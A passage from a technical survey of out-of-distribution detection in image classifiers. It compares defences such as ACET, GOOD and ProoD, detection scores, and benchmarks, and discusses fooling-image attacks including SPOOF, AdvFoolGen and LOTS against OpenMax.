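The choice of outliers matters for much the same reason as in the extra-class experiments. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the network memorised the pattern of the distortion and got no better at detecting anything else. More varied outliers helped. In one test with outliers from CIFAR-100, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 30 clearly improved detection, but adding more made little difference. They also tried outlier exposure with a separate "reject" class and found it less effective than training the network to give low confidence across the ordinary classes, which is another reason not to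 judge all retraining by the extra-class method.

### Training against the worst nearby image

Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the outliers themselves and offers no guarantee about the images around them. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters, using noise as the outliers. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred them and stretched the contrast. Their simpler method, CEDA, adds the following term to the usual loss, where $Z$ is a noise image:

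$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_k \ln p_k(Z)\right]$$

This penalises the largest probability, so like outlier exposure it favours an even spread. Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), penalises the most confident image that an attack can find near each noise image:

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{\lVert u - Z \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_k \ln p_k(u)\right]$$

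The condition under the first maximum means that no pixel value in $u$ may differ from $Z$ by more than $\varepsilon$, which was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each training step, a 40-step gradient attack searches for $u$, and the network then learns to be less confident about it. The test attack used 200 steps. These are the average confidences for CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
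|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The altered noise is a kind of fooling image because it does not look like any class. CEDA lowered the classifier's confidence on ordinary noise but failed almost completely once an attacker altered the noise, while ACET still worked. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

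ACET had little effect on accuracy. The error rate went from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10, from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST and from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. ACET provides no guarantee, because the attack used in training may miss the worst image. The theorem about ReLU networks still applies, so multiplying an input by a large enough factor produces high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, 3.4% of them got more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% of them after ordinary training. On the SVHN house numbers, half of the clipped images got more than 95% confidence even after ACET.

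An attacker can also use images far from noise. SPOOF starts from a black image and leaves most of it black. The noise images all have bright pixels after the contrast adjustment, so a nearly black image is outside the region that ACET searches. The network may still be less confident on such an image, but its training didn't directly ensure this.

Stronger attacks later did much better against ACET. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it with photographs as the outliers and allowed changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value. This kind of training makes confidence nearly flat around the outliers, so the gradient can be exactly zero and a simple gradient attack fails to make progress. They therefore started their attacks from several points and added a random search that needs no gradient. For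 a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, ACET's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.046, which means the altered house numbers nearly always got higher confidence than real CIFAR-10 images. ATOM, another defence that trains on altered outliers, fell from 0.944 to 0.241.

### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate avoids the problem of weak test attacks by proving an upper limit on confidence for every image within a set distance of a given image. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute the limit with interval bound propagation. The calculation starts with a range of values for each pixel and works out the possible range of every unit in each layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges can be wider than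 necessary because the calculation treats a unit's inputs as if they varied independently, but the true value can't fall outside them.

At the last layer, this gives an upper bound $\overline{f_k - f_l}$ on how far the score of any class $k$ can exceed that of any other class $l$. The method, called GOOD, adds a loss for each outlier that shrinks the largest of these bounds:

$$\ln\left(\frac{\left(\max_{k,l} \overline{f_k - f_l}\right)^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

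The logarithm keeps the bounds from outweighing the ordinary loss early in training, when they can be thousands of times too large. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way provably gives less than 22.7% confidence to a photograph of a chimpanzee and to every image within 0.01 of it. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as small. A year later, the same three researchers judged it more harshly, because the bounds are useful only in fairly shallow networks, which limited accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 91%. When they retrained GOOD with a different set of outliers, its accuracy was 87.4%, and they couldn't get it above 25% on CIFAR-100.

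Their second method, ProoD, divides the work between two networks. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is of the familiar kind. A normal classifier of any design gives the class probabilities $c_k(x)$, and the final probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

If the discriminator rejects an image completely, every class gets $1/K$, whatever the classifier's answer. Since $c_k$ can't exceed 1, the final confidence is at most

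$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x) + \frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes and a $q$ of 0.2, that is 28%. Only the discriminator needs a certificate. If $g$ is its raw score, so that $q = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, its training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \ln\left(1 + e^{-g(x_r)}\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} \ln\left(1 + e^{\overline{g}(z_s)}\right)$$

Here the $x_r$ are real training images, the $z_s$ are outliers, and $\overline{g}(z_s)$ is the upper bound on $g$ for all images within 0.01 of $z_s$. The classifier then trains with outlier exposure on the combined probabilities while the discriminator stays fixed.

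ProoD also avoids the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The units feeding into that layer can't be negative. If at least some of them keep growing as an input moves outwards in a fixed direction, the negative weights push $g$ towards minus infinity, $q$ towards zero and every class probability towards $1/K$. The proof requires this condition, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

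They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using house numbers and smooth random noise as the unfamiliar images. "Attacked" is the AUROC after their attack changes each value in the unfamiliar images by up to 0.01. "Guaranteed" is a proven lower bound on the AUROC under any such attack, and it is zero for methods without a certificate.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers, attacked | House numbers, guaranteed | Noise, attacked | Noise, guaranteed |
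|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.003 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.000 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.046 | 0 | 0.402 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.768 | 0.434 | 0.899 | 0.729 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.541 | 0.533 | 0.388 | 0.382 |

The GOOD row is for a version that applies the bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers. It resisted the attacks best but lost nearly 8 points of accuracy, while ProoD lost almost no accuracy. ProoD's guarantee for house numbers is barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and its guarantee for noise, which is closer to a fooling image than house numbers are, is worse than guessing. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, ProoD's guarantees were higher, at 0.527 for noise and 0.575 to 0.674 for photographs of flowers, aircraft and cars.

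These guarantees are also too weak for an operator who has to set a threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that no method at the time, including their own, could guarantee a useful limit on the share of attacked images a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of real ones. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) adds that certified methods can't match adversarial training when each value may change by 8/255, about three times the distance in the table.

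Fooling images usually involve much larger changes. A distance of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the 255-step brightness scale, while SPOOF can move a pixel from black to full brightness. A certificate for a black image therefore doesn't cover the images that SPOOF makes from it. Regardless of distance, though, ProoD's formula means that an attacker who wants 99% confidence with ten classes has to raise $q$ to at least 98.9% as well as fool the classifier. Gupta and colleagues tested SPOOF only against the extra-class method, and Meinke and colleagues kept their attacks within a fixed distance of each outlier, so neither experiment shows how hard it would be to do both with a search that can change pixels freely.

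## How later detectors fare on synthetic images and adaptive attacks

Most detectors since OpenMax also leave the trained network unchanged. They compute one number from its class scores, or from the features in its second-to-last layer, and reject the image if the number is too low. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared eleven such detectors on photographs and on simple synthetic images such as noise, stripes and plain black.

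### What the scores measure

The simplest is softmax confidence, which ignores the overall level of the class scores. The energy score keeps that level by taking the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula:

$$E(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Class scores of 10, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as scores of 0, −8 and −9, but the first set has an energy of 10 and the second has an energy of 0. Low energy counts as suspicious, so a detector could reject the second set.

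The two scores are related by $\ln p_{\max} = z_{\max} - E$, so at 99% confidence or more, the energy is within about 0.01 of the top class score. Whether energy catches a fooling image depends on how the search raised the confidence. Suppose a classifier gives all 1,000 classes a score of 0 on a blank image, for an energy of 6.9. Raising the target class to 11.5 gives it 99% confidence and an energy of 11.5. Lowering the other 999 classes to −11.5 gives the same confidence but an energy of almost zero. A search that rewards only confidence rewards both images equally, but energy can catch only the second kind.

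The Mahalanobis score looks at the features instead. It measures how far an image's features $h$ are from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, relative to how much real images vary:

$$s(x) = -\min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread of training images around their class means. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 within a class and another has 0.1, and the two vary independently. A deviation of 1 unit from the class mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 100 for the second. The score can therefore detect an unusual feature value even if the last layer gives that feature no weight.

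A variant, relative Mahalanobis, takes the distance to a class mean and subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all training images. This helps with unfamiliar photographs that resemble a known class, but it can discard useful evidence. If the class means don't differ along some direction, an image that is unusual in that direction increases both distances equally, so their difference stays the same.

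Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales each image's features to length 1, giving $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and uses the distance to the $K$-th closest training image:

$$s(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(K)} \rVert$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues used $K = 1000$. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so an image must be close to most of a class, or to parts of several, to score well. A fooling image that resembles only a handful of odd training photographs would score poorly.

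Two other scores matter for the results. The cosine score uses the angle between an image's features and the nearest class mean. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training images mainly vary. It converts that amount into a score for an extra class and applies softmax, which gives a probability for "none of these", much as OpenMax does.

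### Seventeen easy tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues call their synthetic images unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software. There are 17 kinds, with 400 images of each, including several types of noise, photographs with shuffled pixels, coloured stripes, blurred blobs, and plain black, white or grey images. The images were not optimised to fool a network.

Each detector's threshold accepts 95% of real ImageNet photographs. A detector fails a test if, at that threshold, it accepts more than 10% of the synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues count failures because an average could hide a serious one. For example, a covered lens or a broken camera can produce a black picture, so a detector that accepts black pictures has a practical problem however well it does on the other 16 tests.

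The table gives the number of failed tests for five networks. The first four trained on a larger image collection as well as ImageNet, and DeiT3-B trained on ImageNet alone.

| Network | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BiT-m | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
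| DeiT3-B | 3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

How well a score works depends on the network. On BiT-m, Mahalanobis passed every test while softmax failed 11, but on EfficientNet-B7 Mahalanobis failed 15 and softmax passed them all. Across 26 networks, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 networks, while the cosine score did so on only seven.

On a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted every black, white and grey image and every image of random black-or-bright noise. Softmax confidence rejected all of these but accepted 60.5% of the images of horizontal stripes.

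Bitterwolf and colleagues don't explain why a feature distance would accept a black square. One possibility is that a blank image activates few features and ends up near the middle of the training data. With a thousand or more features, a typical photograph is far from its own class mean because small deviations add up. An image in the middle could therefore be closer to some class mean than most real members of that class are.

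This matters for SPOOF, which starts from a black image. If the detector accepts black, the attacker only has to keep the image accepted while raising the classifier's confidence. Requiring an image to pass both the softmax and Mahalanobis tests would exclude the plain black square on this ConvNeXt-B. It might not exclude a black square with a few hundred coloured dots, which could have a high enough softmax confidence and still be close enough to black to pass Mahalanobis.

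### The same scores on photographs

Good results on the synthetic tests don't carry over to photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and checked by eye that none contained an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This table shows the percentage of NINCO photographs that each detector wrongly accepts at the same threshold, averaged over the 64 classes.

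| Network | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 51.9 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 62.7 | 46.0 |
| BiT-m | 67.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 87.4 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| DeiT3-B | 67.3 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 67.1 |

On DeiT3-B, the energy detector passes all 17 synthetic tests but accepts 87.6% of the unfamiliar photographs. Nearest-neighbour detection on ViT-B also passes all the synthetic tests, but does worse than plain softmax on photographs. Mahalanobis on ViT-B, the best combination of detector and model in the study, accepts more than a quarter of the NINCO photographs.

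The hand-checking revealed a problem in older results, including those for OpenMax. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from the open-set collection that Bendale and Boult had used. Of the clear cases, 26.9% contained an object from a known class. One of the supposedly unknown categories was "organ pipe", though "organ" is an ImageNet class. OpenMax's published score therefore counts some correct acceptances as errors.

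### Benchmarks from 2026

Training affects these scores even when the network's design stays fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Its eight test collections included the 17 unit tests as a "synthetic" group.

Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then roughly levelled off on average. The correlation with accuracy was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Some detectors, including ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy, did noticeably worse on the most accurate networks. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to training methods such as blending two photographs into one, which make the features sparser and the top class scores more alike.

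Results varied more between networks and detectors on the synthetic images than on photographs close to the known classes. An operator who updates a classifier to a more accurate version of the same design should repeat the tests on synthetic images, since the old results may no longer hold.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested much newer networks, including DINOv3-7B, on photographs chosen to be hard. The images came from ImageNet's validation set, where human checkers could not assign 2,597 pictures to any of the 1,000 classes. After a further check, 655 of these clearly showed something outside those classes. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

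Among networks trained or adapted on ImageNet labels, the best pairing with one of the 21 detectors accepted 64.4% of these images, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of real ones. The best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. No combination of network and detector in the study, which also covered image-text models, accepted fewer than 51%. A version of Mahalanobis that first scales the features to length 1 was the best detector for six of the eight networks, though its lead over the runner-up was small.

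These photographs are nearly the opposite of fooling images. A photograph of a Denison barb shows a real fish that differs from the known classes in its details, while the baseball pattern shares only details with a baseball. The benchmark shows that larger networks haven't solved the problem of detecting unfamiliar objects, but it provides very little evidence about whether they reject optimised patterns.

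### Image-text models as a second opinion

An image-text model such as CLIP could check another classifier's label, but the result depends heavily on how one scores the matches between image and text. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran two versions of CLIP on the unit tests, using the ImageNet class names as text. When the score was the raw strength of the best match, the two versions failed 15 and 14 of the 17 tests. With a softmax over all the class names, the first failed one test and the second failed none. Their remark that CLIP does well on the unit tests is true only of the softmax score.

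Neither version did well on photographs. The larger CLIP model accepted 67.1% of NINCO with the softmax score.

Other methods add a list of words for things that are *not* among the known classes. As Rozumnyi and colleagues describe the idea, the score is the share of an image's total match that goes to known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{\cos(x, t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(x, t_c)/\tau} + \sum_m e^{\cos(x, \hat{t}_m)/\tau}}$$

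The $t_c$ are the known names, the $\hat{t}_m$ are the added words, and $\tau$ is 0.01. Because $\tau$ is so small, slight differences in how well they match can change the score a lot. If one known name matches at 0.30, one added word matches at 0.33 and all the others match much less well, the score is below 5%.

For fooling images, the added words could include "static" or "abstract pattern". Evolving a pattern against ResNet-50 alone wouldn't particularly favour a match with "baseball" in CLIP, so this might work against an attacker who doesn't know about the second model, but one who does can optimise against both. Freiberger and colleagues' meaningless image matched ten artwork titles at 0.54 or more, far higher than real pictures do. If those titles were the known names and the added words matched at 0.30, the formula would give the image a score of almost 100%.

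A softmax over the ten titles would do better here, because ten nearly equal matches leave each title with a probability of only around 10% to 20%. But this works only because the image was meant to match every title, and it wouldn't expose an image optimised for just one.

### Models of what images are likely

In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues suggested the more direct approach of using a density model alongside the classifier. The classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given image, while the density model estimates $p(x)$, how probable the image is among images like those it was trained on. If $p(x)$ is low, a system could distrust the label however confident the classifier is. They couldn't try this because the density models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

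Better density models arrived within a few years, but their likelihoods did not reliably distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The house-number images are smoother and plainer, and their colour values fall well inside CIFAR-10's range. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its likelihood.

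A simple model shows how this can happen without any fault in the training. Suppose each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values follows an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of the density is then

$$\ln p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The image with the highest density under this model has every value at 0, which is a flat grey square. The model would practically never produce it. Random images from the model have a squared length of about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, so the grey square, with a squared length of 0, is 39 standard deviations away.

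Static would probably get a low likelihood from a model trained on photographs, so the 2015 proposal might catch directly encoded fooling images. Sparse images are more worrying, because a black square with five coloured dots is smoother than almost any photograph, and a density model could give it a very high likelihood. The Mahalanobis score has the same weakness in principle, because it is, up to constants, a Gaussian log-density computed on features.

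Researchers have tried several repairs:

- **Typicality** rejects an image if its likelihood is unusually low *or* unusually high. It accepts $x$ only if $\lvert -\ln p(x) - H \rvert \le \varepsilon$, where $H$ is the average of $-\ln p$ for real images.
- **Likelihood ratios** subtract the log-likelihood under a second model, which has learned only general image statistics. Smoothness raises both values and largely cancels out.
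- **Complexity corrections** use $\log_2 p(x) + L(x)$, where $L(x)$ is the image's size in bits after lossless compression. A plain image compresses well, so it gets less credit.

A typicality test would reject the grey square in the example above. But it checks only one number, so any image with a squared length near 3,072 passes, whatever it shows. An attacker could therefore add a little noise to a plain image until its likelihood looks normal. The other two repairs each check a different number, but an attacker who can compute that number can search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the check.

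### Comparing objects with their surroundings

Context-consistency checks use the rest of the scene to judge a label. They are used with object detectors, networks that find and label several objects in one picture. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known version. For each object, the system collects features of the object, the other objects, the background and the whole scene. It has one small network per class, trained on normal photographs to reproduce these combinations of features. If an attack makes the object detector label a stop sign as a toaster, the "toaster" network reproduces the combination badly because its training data contained nothing like it. The system flags an object as suspicious when this error is large.

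The check reached an AUROC above 0.95 in most tests on two standard photograph collections. It was designed for adversarial perturbations, which change one object's label and leave the rest of the scene intact. Those results don't apply to fooling images, which usually have no surrounding scene or other objects for comparison.

The check can also miss the attacks it was built to detect. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that choose false labels that fit together. An attacker might make the object detector label the stop sign as a traffic light, or label several objects at once as things that often appear together. Against a context check, these attacks succeeded much more often than attacks that ignored context, even though the attacker never queried the target system.

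### Images that keep working after a defence

In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) trained a generator to make images that are hard to defend against. The generator turns a photograph and a layer of noise into a distorted version of the photograph. Training rewards it for staying close to the photograph, producing images that look real to a second network, keeping its internal code random, and moving the classifier towards the two classes it ranked least likely. The images keep some of the original colours and shapes but are obviously distorted. Ding and colleagues place them between adversarial examples and fooling images.

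They measured how often the label changed. On CIFAR-10, AdvFoolGen changed it for 68.5% to 78.4% of images, depending on how long the generator had trained. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong method for making adversarial examples, managed 100%. The order reversed once the classifier had a defence:

| Defence | Carlini-Wagner | AdvFoolGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.5–78.4% |
| Retraining on the attack's images | 9.2% | 27.3–58.1% |
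| Adversarial training | 41.3% | 59.6–65.3% |
| JPEG compression | 15.7% | 24.4–50.6% |

The retraining row isn't a fair comparison. The defence against Carlini-Wagner used as many attack images as originals, which would be 50,000, while the defence against AdvFoolGen used 5,000 and put them in an extra class. The other rows are better evidence for the main point, that success against an undefended network doesn't predict success against a defended one.

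The retrained network recognised about 95% of the AdvFoolGen images in one test, but between 27% and 58% got past it in the attack. Ding and colleagues explain that the generator makes noticeably different images at different stages of its training, so a network trained on one batch can fail to recognise the next.

The AdvFoolGen paper doesn't report confidence, and a changed label is a much weaker result than near-certainty in a chosen class. It also doesn't test any detection score, such as energy or Mahalanobis. The generated images get past defences because they are varied; the generator wasn't designed to evade a particular detector.

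### LOTS: copying the pattern OpenMax expects

The clearest test of an attack designed for a specific detector comes from Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*. Boult had co-designed OpenMax, the detector under attack. Their method, the logits optimized targeting system (LOTS), changes an image until its activation vector $v(x)$ approaches a chosen target $t$. At each step it computes the gradient

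$$\eta = \nabla_x \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert t - v(x) \rVert^2 \right)$$

and moves the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance. The largest change to any colour value in one step is 1 out of 255. LOTS stops as soon as the system gives the image the intended label, and gives up after 500 steps.

Rozsa and colleagues added OpenMax to GoogLeNet and started from 12 images. Eight were photographs, two were evolved patterns from Nguyen and colleagues, and two were random noise. OpenMax initially rejected all four unrecognisable images, which plain softmax labelled as a coral reef, a coil, velvet and a window screen.

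They then tried to alter each image so that it would be classified as each possible class in turn, using two kinds of target. The crude target is a score of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for all the others. The informed target is the chosen class's mean activation vector, the pattern that OpenMax compares images with. The table shows the percentage of classes reached from each unrecognisable image.

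| Starting image | Softmax, crude target | OpenMax, crude target | OpenMax, mean activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved pattern 1 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 98.2 |
| Evolved pattern 2 | 99.6 | 72.9 | 94.7 |
| Noise 1 | 99.9 | 79.3 | 95.6 |
| Noise 2 | 99.0 | 75.3 | 95.1 |

OpenMax has an advantage over softmax when an attack produces the very low scores that Bendale and Boult had noticed in fooling images. The crude target produces such scores by pushing 999 classes towards −100, and OpenMax blocked about a fifth to a quarter of these attempts. When the attack used mean activation vectors as targets, Rozsa and colleagues found no significant difference between OpenMax and softmax across all 12 images.

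The pictures hardly changed. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the altered noise scored 0.999 and the evolved patterns 0.95 or more, so people would still see noise and abstract patterns. At least for GoogLeNet, then, an image can match a class's whole pattern of scores, including the scores for related classes, closely enough to pass as a member without showing anything a person would recognise.

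Two details limit the result. LOTS stopped at the first success, so the final confidence could be low. One photograph of a stingray was classified as "goldfish" with a probability of only 28.9%. Rozsa and colleagues also accepted whichever class had the highest probability and left out OpenMax's final threshold, which would reject some weak successes. An attacker could continue past the first success, and moving closer to the mean vector should lower the outlier probability further, but they didn't measure how much this would raise confidence.

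LOTS also needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, but it may not need anything from OpenMax. Rozsa and colleagues expect that averaging the activation vectors of several correctly classified photographs would work about as well as using OpenMax's stored means.

### Attacking the other scores

LOTS works on any layer, so an attacker could use it to target the features that later detectors use. An image whose features equal a class mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score. For nearest-neighbour detection, the target could be a photograph in a crowded part of the training data. Kumano and colleagues' sparse images, which match a photograph's features in the second-to-last layer, already come close to such an attack. Researchers would need to test how often it succeeds against each score, since matching a feature vector exactly may be harder than getting near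 it.

An attacker without the weights could adapt SPOOF, which Gupta and colleagues tested on ordinary and retrained networks but not against any detection score. The attacker would make a small change to the method, keeping a new pixel only if confidence rises and the detector still accepts the image. If the system returns no probabilities for rejected images, the search has to start from an accepted image, which could be plain black if the detector accepts it.

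A fair test of a detector would run this modified search for each target class with a stated number of queries, and count an image as a success only if it passes the detector and gets the intended label with high confidence. It would also report how many real photographs the detector rejects at the same threshold.
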